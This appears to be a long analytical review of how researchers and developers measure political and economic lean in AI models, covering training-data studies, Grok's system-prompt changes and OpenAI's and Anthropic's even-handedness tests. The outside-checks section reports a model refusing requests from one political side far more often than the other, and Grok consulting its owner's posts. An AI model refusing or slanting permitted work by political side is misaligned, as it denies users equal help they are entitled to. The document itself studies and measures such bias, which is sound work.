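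(15 × 80 + 45 × 40) / 60 = 50

This time A and B really do differ, but the measured difference has disappeared. The table shows how far B appears to lie above A under three ways of handling refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | First case (no real difference) | Second case (B ten points higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | +13.3 | 0 |
| Score them as 50 | +8 | 0 |
| Compare only questions that both answered | 0 | +10 |

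Scoring a refusal as the midpoint doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the refusal as a moderate opinion. Comparing only the questions that both assistants answered gives the right result here, but only because B's assistant would have answered the refused questions the same way as the others. In practice, a model may refuse the questions on which its answers would be most unusual. Researchers who use this method should therefore report how often each model refused, and on which subjects.

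A more cautious method is to calculate the most that the refusals could change the average. In the first case, B's average would be 38 if all 40 refused questions had scored 0, and 78 if they had all scored 100. So B could be anywhere from 12 points below A to 28 points above it.

Timoneda applied a similar test to how far each model's answers on abortion moved towards the user's side with each step on the five-point identity scale. For GPT-5.5, which seldom refused, the shift had to be between 0.32 and 1.08 points, so its answers certainly moved towards the user's side. For Claude, the shift could have been anywhere from −2.55 to +2.59 points.

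## Tracing differences to training choices

To show that one training choice changed a model's economic lean, researchers need to test the model before and after applying that choice, using the same economic items, prompts and scoring.

Training experiments need a control, because any further training can change a model's answers. Suppose a model scores 50 on a scale from 0 (most market-leaning) to 100 (most intervention-leaning). It scores 58 after training on essays in favour of price controls, but a copy trained for just as long on cookery articles scores 55. The argument in the essays then accounts for only three of the eight points.

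Even a perfect experiment shows only what effect a training choice can have. To explain a gap between two developers' models, researchers would also need to know that the developers made different choices, and developers of closed models seldom disclose how they trained them.

### Pretraining text

Pretraining a large model twice is too expensive for most researchers, so pretraining experiments use small models. Feng and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six similarly sized collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left on the political compass, and right-leaning text moved them right.

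The economic effects were small. On a 20-point scale, RoBERTa's economic score changed by an average of 0.90 points after training on news and 0.61 after training on Reddit posts. Training on more text, for more passes, still left the score near the centre. Text from the political right doesn't necessarily teach a model to favour markets. RoBERTa scored further left on economics when trained on right-leaning Reddit posts written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 than when trained on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up anti-establishment economic views.

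Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied much larger collections without changing them. They focused mainly on OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the versions of the model from each stage of training. They used two language models to label each document in large samples of the data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

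| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

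Political documents were rarer in the post-training data, but they leaned further left. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a test on news.

Ceron and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Three are economic: free-market policy (including deregulation and privatisation), fiscal restraint, and a larger welfare state. Each collection's stance on a policy is:

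stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 397 documents supported free-market policy and 1,153 opposed it, which gives (397 − 1,153) / 1,550, or −0.49. On balance, the documents in every collection opposed free-market policy and fiscal restraint and supported a larger welfare state.

To compare the models with their data, the researchers put 239 statements from European voting websites to each model, in 72 versions and 30 times per version. OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage of training, and only the strength of the lean varied. Across the eight policies, the base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3. The instruction-tuned model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the instruction-tuning data.

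Each of these correlations uses only eight points, and they can't show that a model's own data shaped it. The four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon 2's training data almost as well as its own. A stronger test would compare how closely each model resembles its own training data with how closely it resembles other models' data. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are not causal.

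The choice of pretraining text may be one source of house effects on economic policy. Free-market policy was one of only two subjects on which The Pile and RefinedWeb both differed significantly from both of OLMo 3's pretraining collections, and the strength of the stance differed roughly twofold. The collections didn't differ significantly on fiscal restraint. Developers who choose different web text might therefore end up with models that oppose deregulation to different degrees, but probably not with models on opposite sides.

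The effect of post-training data also varied by economic subject. OLMo 3's instruction-tuning and preference data both expressed significantly stronger support for the welfare state than the pretraining collections did. Free-market policy was the only subject on which the pretraining text expressed the stronger stance.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version comes closer to a controlled test, since both share their pretraining. Lee and colleagues did this for two of Alibaba's models, using their test of causal predictions. As before, a positive accuracy gap means the model is more accurate on findings that match intervention-leaning expectations.

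| Model | Version | Accuracy, uncontested items | Accuracy, contested items | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-14B | Base | 53.7% | 44.3% | +11.5 | −2.0 |
| Qwen 3-14B | Post-trained | 69.3% | 52.2% | +16.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Base | 55.7% | 46.3% | +9.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Post-trained | 71.6% | 57.5% | +20.3 | +16.9 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the lean may begin in pretraining and that post-training can sharpen it. The results fit that account, but they could also arise because base models are bad at following instructions and may sometimes guess. Guessing shrinks the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of finding because guesses are equally accurate on both.

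A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the base version of Qwen 3-14B knows exactly what the post-trained version knows, but picks one of the four possible answers at random on some share of the items. Random picks are right 25% of the time, so to lower its accuracy on uncontested items from 69.3% to 53.7%, it would have to guess on about 35% of them:

0.65 × 69.3 + 0.35 × 25 = 53.8

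The same amount of guessing would shrink the accuracy gap from 16.4 points to 0.65 × 16.4, or about 10.7. The base model's actual gap was 11.5, so guessing could account for the entire difference between the two versions. For Qwen 3-8B, the same calculation gives a base gap of about 13.4, but the actual gap was 9.9, which leaves 3.5 points of the 10.4-point difference between versions unexplained. That remainder is about as large as the standard error of a single model's gap.

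Guessing would also lower the directional error scores, to about +2 for the 14B model and +5 for the 8B model. The base models actually scored a few points lower, so post-training may have added some lean. But data from two models by one developer can't establish how much, or show whether Alibaba's post-training differs from other developers' in this respect.

Rozado met the same difficulty with other base models. They scored close to the centre on political questionnaires but leaned slightly left on the other three measures, and all of them ranked as less slanted than any conversational model. Rozado put a few neutral questions and answers before each questionnaire item to show the base models what to do, but still suspects that incoherent replies pulled their scores towards zero.

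One way to avoid the problem is to measure word probabilities instead of asking the model for an answer. Feng and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, comparing the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "disagree" to fill a gap in a sentence. Applying a similar method to both versions of a model would make the comparison fairer, because the method depends less on the ability to follow instructions.

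### Learning from ranked answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict annotators' rankings. A slight political preference in the reward model could affect the language model's answers on many subjects. Annotators might introduce such a preference without meaning to. Rozado suggests that they may follow prevailing cultural norms or label answers the way they think their employer expects.

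There is little evidence about this stage. Lee and colleagues cite Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that optimising for truthfulness amplified left-leaning tendencies in larger models. If that holds more widely, a developer could shift its models' politics without rewarding any political opinion. However, the finding concerns left and right in general, and a model could move left on climate policy without changing its answers about rent control.

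OLMo 3 is a more recent example of preference training. It learned directly from pairs of better and worse answers rather than through a reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Left-leaning documents in that data outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than four to one, yet the direction of the model's economic stances stayed the same. The ratio is a limited guide to the data's effect because DPO learns from the contrast within each pair. If both answers lean left, the model may learn nothing about politics from that pair.

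A direct test would give reward models pairs of answers about tariffs or rent control that are equally accurate and well written but recommend opposite policies. Running the test on reward models from several developers could show whether this stage of training produces house effects.

### Political subjects and political direction

Researchers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. Two lines of work on fine-tuning seem to contradict each other.

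In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado deliberately trained models to lean left or right. LeftWingGPT's training set had 34,434 texts totaling 7.6 million tokens (words or word fragments), including left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had written to political questions. RightWingGPT's had 31,848 texts totaling 6.8 million tokens. Each model's answers shifted in the intended direction on four political questionnaires. *PoliTune* (2024) describes a similar way of building one-sided data. Llama 3 70B wrote instructions that conservative or liberal posts could answer, then wrote opposing answers from the other party's point of view.

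*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that the political content of the training data made no consistent difference. The study fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, and ran 2,693 political compass tests on the original and fine-tuned models. The table shows how far each dataset moved the economic score of one of the models, Llama 3 8B. All eight changes were in the same direction.

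| Task | Neutral data | Change | Political data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | 0.45 | News articles | 2.43 |
| Conversation | General chats | 2.17 | Political chats | 0.07 |
| Question answering | Mathematics | 3.20 | Political questions | 0.40 |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | 0.96 less 0.43, or 0.53 | Political news | 0.96 |

Whether the training data was political made no consistent difference to the economic score. Across all four models, neutral and political data each changed the score significantly in 11 of 16 combinations of model and task, and mathematics questions moved it eight times as far as political questions did. The particular dataset did matter, since news articles moved Llama 3 about two points further than film reviews did.

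Both results can be true because a political subject is different from a political direction. The effect of fine-tuning has two parts:

change in score = drift from any further training + push from one-sided answers

Rozado chose training texts that leaned one way, so their content had a large effect. The political datasets in the compass study came from ordinary language tasks. The news articles, for instance, came from the left, right and centre, and the model only had to label them. Because these datasets pushed the model little in either direction, most of the shift was drift, as it was with film reviews and mathematics. A study that tuned only on political text could easily have attributed this shift to the text's political content.

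Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, came closest to the ideal experiment. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position, in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, so the training data differed only in the stance of the answers.

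The left-leaning and right-leaning copies moved in the intended directions on new economics questions and on subjects the training never mentioned, such as criminal justice. On those other subjects, the left-leaning copy shifted an average of 0.168 to the left of the original GPT-4.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the right-leaning copy shifted 0.186 to the right. The balanced copy ended up to the right of the original. Measured from the balanced copy, the right-leaning answers therefore moved the model by less than 0.186, and the left-leaning answers moved it by more than 0.168.

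When Graham and colleagues used 62 practical questions, on matters such as investment portfolios and pricing, slanted answers still produced about three-quarters of the original effect. Training on musical taste also shifted the model's political answers, to the right for country music and to the left for pop, indie and hip-hop. Such cultural associations might explain some of the drift caused by supposedly neutral data, though it is hard to see what they would be in mathematics.

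The effects were weaker in conditions closer to a developer's training. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data halved the leftward shift, and the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten subject areas. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the shifts were only 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to the right. A commercial developer's post-training data is far more varied than 200 economics answers, so a slanted batch within it might have little effect.

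Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt. On economics questions, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. Two assistants could therefore give the same slanted answers about taxes, one because of its training and the other because of a few paragraphs of instructions.

### Grok's system prompt

xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 are the best-documented case of a developer altering its assistant's political answers. A user of X asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to WUSF (2025), Elon Musk, who runs xAI, objected and promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a frequent concern of Musk's. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that one update that July told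 Grok to "be politically incorrect".

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which allowed *The New York Times* to test the effect of such edits. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's programming interface. They recreated earlier versions by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

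According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the updates to Grok had moved more than half of its answers to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A single left–right score would have averaged these changes and understated the shift on economic questions.

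Editing a system prompt doesn't retrain the model. The clearest evidence that the prompt mattered is that the version xAI sells to businesses, which the *Times* called "Unprompted Grok", gave more neutral answers, according to The Decoder. If training alone had produced the conservative answers, this version should have given them too. The changes over time are slightly weaker evidence, because xAI also released Grok 4 that July, and any change of model between tests would have mixed the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

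The episode therefore shows the effect of a developer's choice about the system prompt, not about training. Studies could miss this effect because many researchers test models through programming interfaces, without the consumer product's system prompt. They would have found a more neutral Grok than the one answering people on X.

Search tools can have a similar effect. In tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering some political questions. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it responded that Zohran Mamdani's proposed $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". Grok didn't mention Musk in most of AFP's tests, but when it did consult his posts, its answer about the minimum wage could have depended on what he had written that week.

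### Do models reflect their creators' ideology?

Direct evidence of a developer's intentions, like Musk's posts, is rare, so most studies can only look for patterns by company or country. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was, in a new conversation and without being told who had written it. The researchers had tagged the figures with positions such as support for free markets or nationalisation, so they could compare how favourably each model described people with different views.

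Western models were relatively critical of figures associated with nationalisation and Marxism, while Russian models were relatively favourable to them. Among American models, xAI's Grok was more favourable than Google's Gemini to figures associated with economic self-reliance and centralised authority. Self-reliance usually involves protection from imports, a form of state intervention, so this result isn't evidence that Grok favoured markets. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was relatively favourable to figures associated with central planning.

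The prompts in these comparisons are closer to ordinary use than a political quiz is, since a user might well ask who a politician was. But a figure tagged with support for free markets also has a nationality, a party and a reputation, any of which could affect the description. The researchers also chose Google and xAI for the most detailed comparison because the two companies' models were at opposite ends of the American range, and comparing extremes makes differences between companies look larger than they typically are.

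The title claims more than this design can support, since Buyl and colleagues inferred the creators' ideology from where a company is based or what people commonly believe about it, and did not measure it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, which is hard to explain by the politics of the people who run these companies. Only Meta and Mistral had more than one model in the study, so most of the differences between companies could equally be differences between individual models.

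The regional pattern is more convincing because it involves several companies in each region, and differences remained among models answering in the same language. Buyl and colleagues argue that developers' design choices must therefore matter, not only the text available in each language. That is reasonable, but the selection of training text is itself a design choice. A Russian company's models might differ from an American company's because of web text, annotators, legal pressure or instructions from management, and any of these could produce the same correlation with country. The researchers say they didn't try to identify causes.

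### Shared text, borrowed outputs, size and age

Developers can make different choices and still end up with similar models, because they draw on much of the same web text. Among the open models that Ceron and colleagues considered, OLMo 3 and another developer's SmolLM3 share seven training datasets. Even the collections that the researchers selected for having no datasets in common contained similar political positions.

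Training on another developer's outputs can also make models more alike. It is common to fine-tune a model on answers written by a stronger one, as Graham and colleagues did when they trained GPT-4.1 on text by Claude. Suppose developer A's choices put its models at 60 on the scale from markets to intervention, and developer B's own choices would put its models at 50. If B trains on answers from A's models and its own models move halfway towards them, B's models will score 55. The measured gap will then be five points instead of the ten that the developers' own choices would have produced. An outsider might also attribute B's lean to its own choices when B had copied it from A without noticing.

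A model trained on another model's answers might pick up that model's economic lean even if the political questions are removed. Graham and colleagues avoided having GPT-4.1 write its own training answers because Cloud and colleagues (2026) had found that language models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data they write. To test this, researchers could train copies of one base model on non-political answers from several developers' models and see whether each copy's economic lean moved towards that of the model that supplied its answers.

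Size and release date may have hidden real house effects in Lee and colleagues' causal tests, but they can also create apparent ones. Lee and colleagues report that *Large Means Left* found that agreement with left-leaning parties rose steadily with a model's number of parameters.

Whether to adjust for model size depends on the question. A study of what a company's users read should not adjust for size, because the company chose to offer them a small model. To find out whether the company's data or annotators produced the lean, researchers should compare models of similar size and age. Otherwise, the company's decision to use a smaller model to save on computing costs will look like a political decision.

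## How developers test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias in their models. Developers are well placed to do this because they can test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the result. Both companies' tests mainly measure even-handedness, which means responding to requests from opposing political sides equally well and equally willingly. Neither test measures which way a model leans on economic policy.

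### OpenAI's five versions of each question

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company drew the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. About 13% of the questions concern the economy and work. OpenAI published the test in October 2025, after a July executive order against "woke" AI in government. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that it was unclear how companies could comply with the order.

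Each topic has five questions, which differ in their political slant and in how emotional they are. OpenAI's published examples are about immigration and family life. The same pattern applied to the minimum wage might look like this:

| Slant | Invented question |
|---|---|
| Liberal, charged | Why do greedy corporations get away with paying starvation wages? |
| Liberal, mild | Why do conservatives oppose a higher minimum wage? |
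| Neutral | How would a higher minimum wage affect workers, employers and prices? |
| Conservative, mild | What are the biggest costs of raising the minimum wage? |
| Conservative, charged | Why do socialists want to destroy small businesses with wage mandates? |

Another model, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, grades the answers for five kinds of bias. An answer to the last question in the table could dismiss the user's view, for instance by putting "wage mandates" in scare quotes (user invalidation). It could amplify the user's anger by agreeing that politicians are wrecking small firms (user escalation). It could present a view on the minimum wage as the model's own (personal political expression), or cover job losses but not the workers who would earn more (asymmetric coverage). It could also decline, without a good reason, to discuss the subject (political refusal).

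One-sided coverage doesn't count as bias if the user asked for one side, but it is sometimes hard to tell whether they did. Someone who asks for the biggest costs of raising the minimum wage may want only the costs, so the grader has to decide whether leaving out the benefits is bias or a direct answer.

The grader combines the five into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the two versions of GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour did not score zero.

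The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Biased answers usually contained personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation, while refusals and dismissals of the user were rare.

The overall score doesn't show which way a model leans, so one that argued for government intervention in every answer could score the same as one that always argued for free markets. The stronger effect of charged liberal questions hints at a direction, but it shows how far the models followed a user, which may differ from what they would write unprompted.

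OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the share of political responses with signs of bias must be higher, by an amount that depends on how often people discuss politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, or 10% if only 0.1% of responses were political. The estimate must also depend on a cut-off for what counts as a sign of bias, since even the reference answers score above zero.

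### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month after OpenAI's test, instead gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides and compares the responses. For example, one user might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a minimum wage of $17 an hour, and the other for an essay against it. The model would be at fault if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one user and a few bullet points for the other, but not for arguing the side each user requested.

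The set has 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the test, describes the tasks as common ways users might ask for help. They include essays, stories, jokes, evaluations of evidence and questions about what the model would support.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which both responses are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. The second is how often a response acknowledges the other side, and the third is how often the model refuses. The table gives the scores as percentages. Anthropic gives no exact figures in its text for Gemini and GPT-5 on the last two measures, but its rankings imply upper limits.

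| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges the other side | Refusals | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97 | below 31 | below 9 | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96 | 34 | near 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95 | 46 | 5 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94 | 35 | 3 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89 | below 31 | below 9 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66 | 31 | 9 | Yes |

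Anthropic treats the top four models as similar. It used system prompts where they were publicly available, so GPT-5 and Gemini had none, while Claude had one that included an instruction to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. GPT-5 might have scored higher with the instructions that ChatGPT users get, although Gemini came first without a system prompt.

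The two methods would treat the same minimum wage answer differently. If a user asks what raising the minimum wage would do and the model adds that it personally favours an increase, OpenAI's grader marks the opinion as bias. Anthropic's grader would mainly check whether a user on the other side got an equally helpful response.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic has repeated its test on newer models. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives April 2026 scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reported results with and without the system prompt. Without it, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from requests for humorous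 stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October, the company was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

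The score rose 3.4 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, more than the three-point range among the top four models in the 2025 comparison. A difference that small between two developers' models could therefore disappear or reverse with the next release. Scores are also approaching the test's maximum. A model that scores 99% fails only about 14 of the 1,350 pairs, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a model that scores slightly lower.

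OpenAI's October 2025 scores are for GPT-5 and its predecessors. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven points OpenAI considers most important about the launch's safety. These include cybersecurity, alignment and resistance to manipulation, but not political bias.

Anthropic, a competitor, measured the scores in the table for Google, xAI and Meta. It used xAI's and Meta's published system prompts, which made the tests of their models more realistic. Anthropic's comparison included no Chinese developer's model, and OpenAI tested only its own models, so neither shows whether DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models are less even-handed than American ones.

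### Why an even-handed model can still lean

Suppose two models each write equally good essays for and against a $17 minimum wage. Both get full marks for even-handedness on that pair, but the essays would not show if one model forecast no job losses and recommended the increase while the other forecast heavy losses and advised against it.

Anthropic's set includes requests for the model's opinion, but the grader compares the depth and quality of the two responses, not the position they take. A model that supported the increase in both responses, with equal courtesy and detail, might lose few marks. OpenAI's grader would penalise the recommendation as a personal opinion but would be less likely to penalise the forecast, especially if the answer also mentioned the opposing view. A model that had learned never to volunteer opinions would do well on OpenAI's test, whatever it recommended when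 a user insisted.

Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, one point below Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two developers' models differed widely on two other measures, and in opposite directions. On Sakhawat and colleagues' political compass test, Google's models were much further towards intervention than Grok 4, while the American readers in Hall's second round of ratings saw more left-wing slant in Grok than in Gemini. The three measures cover different subjects, and the compass and reader studies may not have tested the same Google model.

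Treating two sides alike can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's grader checks whether both responses offer similarly strong evidence, but on some economic questions one side has stronger evidence. Nearly all of the Clark Center's panel agreed in 2018 that global supply chains had made tariffs more costly. A model that argued the opposite case just as convincingly might have to exaggerate weak evidence. Anthropic's stated aims for Claude include being factually accurate and presenting multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The paired scores don't measure whether the essays are true.

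### Economics inside an overall score

Both companies' headline results average over all subjects, which can hide a problem confined to economics. Suppose a model scores 0.40 for bias on the 13% of OpenAI's questions about the economy and work, and 0.05 on everything else. Its overall score would be:

0.13 × 0.40 + 0.87 × 0.05 = 0.096

That is lower than GPT-4o's worst-case score, despite fairly serious bias on economic questions.

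A model can also score well on Anthropic's test while failing many of the economic pairs. If 20 of the 150 topics were economic, they would account for 180 pairs. A model that failed half of those and passed every other pair would still score 93%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's result in 2025. Anthropic weights all pairs equally but acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public.

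Anthropic has published its dataset and grader instructions, so researchers could fairly easily pick out the economic topics, run several models from each developer and report a separate score. With 180 pairs, a score of 95% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points if every pair were independent. Pairs on the same topic probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty would be larger. A sample of this size would be enough to distinguish a model like Llama 4 from the others, but not to rank the top four.

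### Graders from the same developer

A Claude model grades Anthropic's test and a GPT model grades OpenAI's. Each grader may give higher scores to answers written in its own style, or miss the same points that its developer's other models leave out. Strong favouritism seems unlikely in Anthropic's comparison, since Claude ranked Google's and xAI's models slightly above Anthropic's.

Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed about even-handedness on 92% of individual pairs. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most pairs pass. The six models averaged a pass rate of about 90%, and two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time. The observed 92% is a little over halfway between that chance level and perfect agreement.

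Across the models' overall scores, Claude's and GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for acknowledging the other side. The correlation was lowest on the measure where Anthropic's own models came first and second. Researchers comparing developers on this measure should be especially careful to use other graders, although the lower correlation doesn't prove favouritism.

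The largest disagreement about even-handedness concerned Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which describes tests on 250 prompts, explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses even though one of them, while seemingly helpful and neutral, did not do what the user had asked. The apparent size of the gap between Meta and the other developers therefore depends partly on whether politely avoiding a request counts as helping.

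Human graders would not settle every case either. In a similar exercise, Anthropic found that human raters agreed only 85% of the time, less often than the models did. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the models are more consistent. That may be true, but models can also agree because they miss the same things, as Timoneda's comparison with a human coder suggested.

A developer can also train its model to meet the standard it tests. OpenAI says it designed its evaluation to train models as well as test them. Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 on traits such as discussing politics without seeming liberal or conservative, and Claude's system prompt asks for the same behaviour. Training a model to meet a standard is legitimate, but a rising score then shows mainly that the training reached its target. Developers would need a different kind of test to find out whether the model's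 economic forecasts or recommendations had changed too.

### The case for measuring even-handedness

Users seldom ask models for a verdict, so developers have a good reason to test how their models help people argue, explain and understand. Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations from one week in autumn 2026. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, or roughly one in 600 of those that touched on politics, policy or social issues. They more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. OpenAI argues that multiple-choice tests like the political compass cover only a small part of everyday use.

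But a request for a vote is an unusually strict definition of a verdict. Someone who asks whether tariffs are a good idea, or whether rent control reduces housing supply, isn't asking how to vote. The rent control question is a request for information, and a model's economic lean can still affect the answer.

Voters also ask for verdicts more often when they have less information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. US ballot measures often concern taxes, public borrowing or the minimum wage, so a model's lean on economic policy could matter most in conversations about them.

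Anthropic also argues from principle that a model which makes a more persuasive case for one side, or refuses to engage with the other, fails to respect users' independence and doesn't help them reach their own judgements. That would be a fault even if the model's own economic views exactly matched the average economist's.

Testing for even-handedness is also practical because it compares a model's response to one side with its response to the other, so it doesn't require a survey of economists or voters to define a neutral position. But someone still has to choose the two sides. A $17 minimum wage could be paired with keeping the current $7.25 or with abolishing the minimum wage. A model that helped equally with both sides of the first pair might refuse to help with one side of the second.

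### Outside checks

The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, ran its own small test after Anthropic announced the 99% scores. It gave 36 mirror-image pairs of prompts to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two models from other developers. To avoid relying on a Claude grader, it used Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemini to grade the two Claude models. Qwen rated Sonnet even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku on 34, and Gemini rated each of them even-handed on 35.

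These results are compatible with Anthropic's but don't replicate them, because the prompts and design were different. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 82%, so a model that fails one pair in ten on average could easily have scored as well.

The Stochastic Parrot also repeated a few prompts to see whether an apparent asymmetry would persist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts, but the Democratic version in only 1 of 10. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This result covers one request to one model, and the request wasn't about economic policy, but it shows why testers need more than one response to each prompt.

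Timoneda points to a different gap in the developers' tests. Both tests use single exchanges and vary the slant of the request rather than what the model knows about the user. They therefore could not have revealed that Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion far more often with strongly conservative users than with anyone else.

Anthropic's low refusal rates also can't be compared with Timoneda's much higher ones, because Anthropic counts a response as a refusal only if it fails to help, and a balanced answer that takes no side is not counted.

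## Disclosure rules and what an audit report should contain

Developers choose what to publish about their models' politics, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's test of political bias produces a score for economic policy. Governments could require more disclosure, but US rules on political neutrality in AI cover only the models that federal agencies buy.

### The US procurement rules

President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* lets agencies buy language models only if the models follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Federal Register, 2025). The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't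 slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The order's examples of bias all concern race or gender, but its principles are broad enough to cover economics. For example, a model that presented one forecast of job losses from a $17 minimum wage as settled would violate the truth-seeking principle.

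The ban on encoding judgements applies only to those encoded intentionally. A developer whose models oppose deregulation because of the web text it happened to collect has not obviously broken it. Developers can also keep a deliberate lean if they are open about it. The order lets them meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results, so for house effects the principle is partly a disclosure rule.

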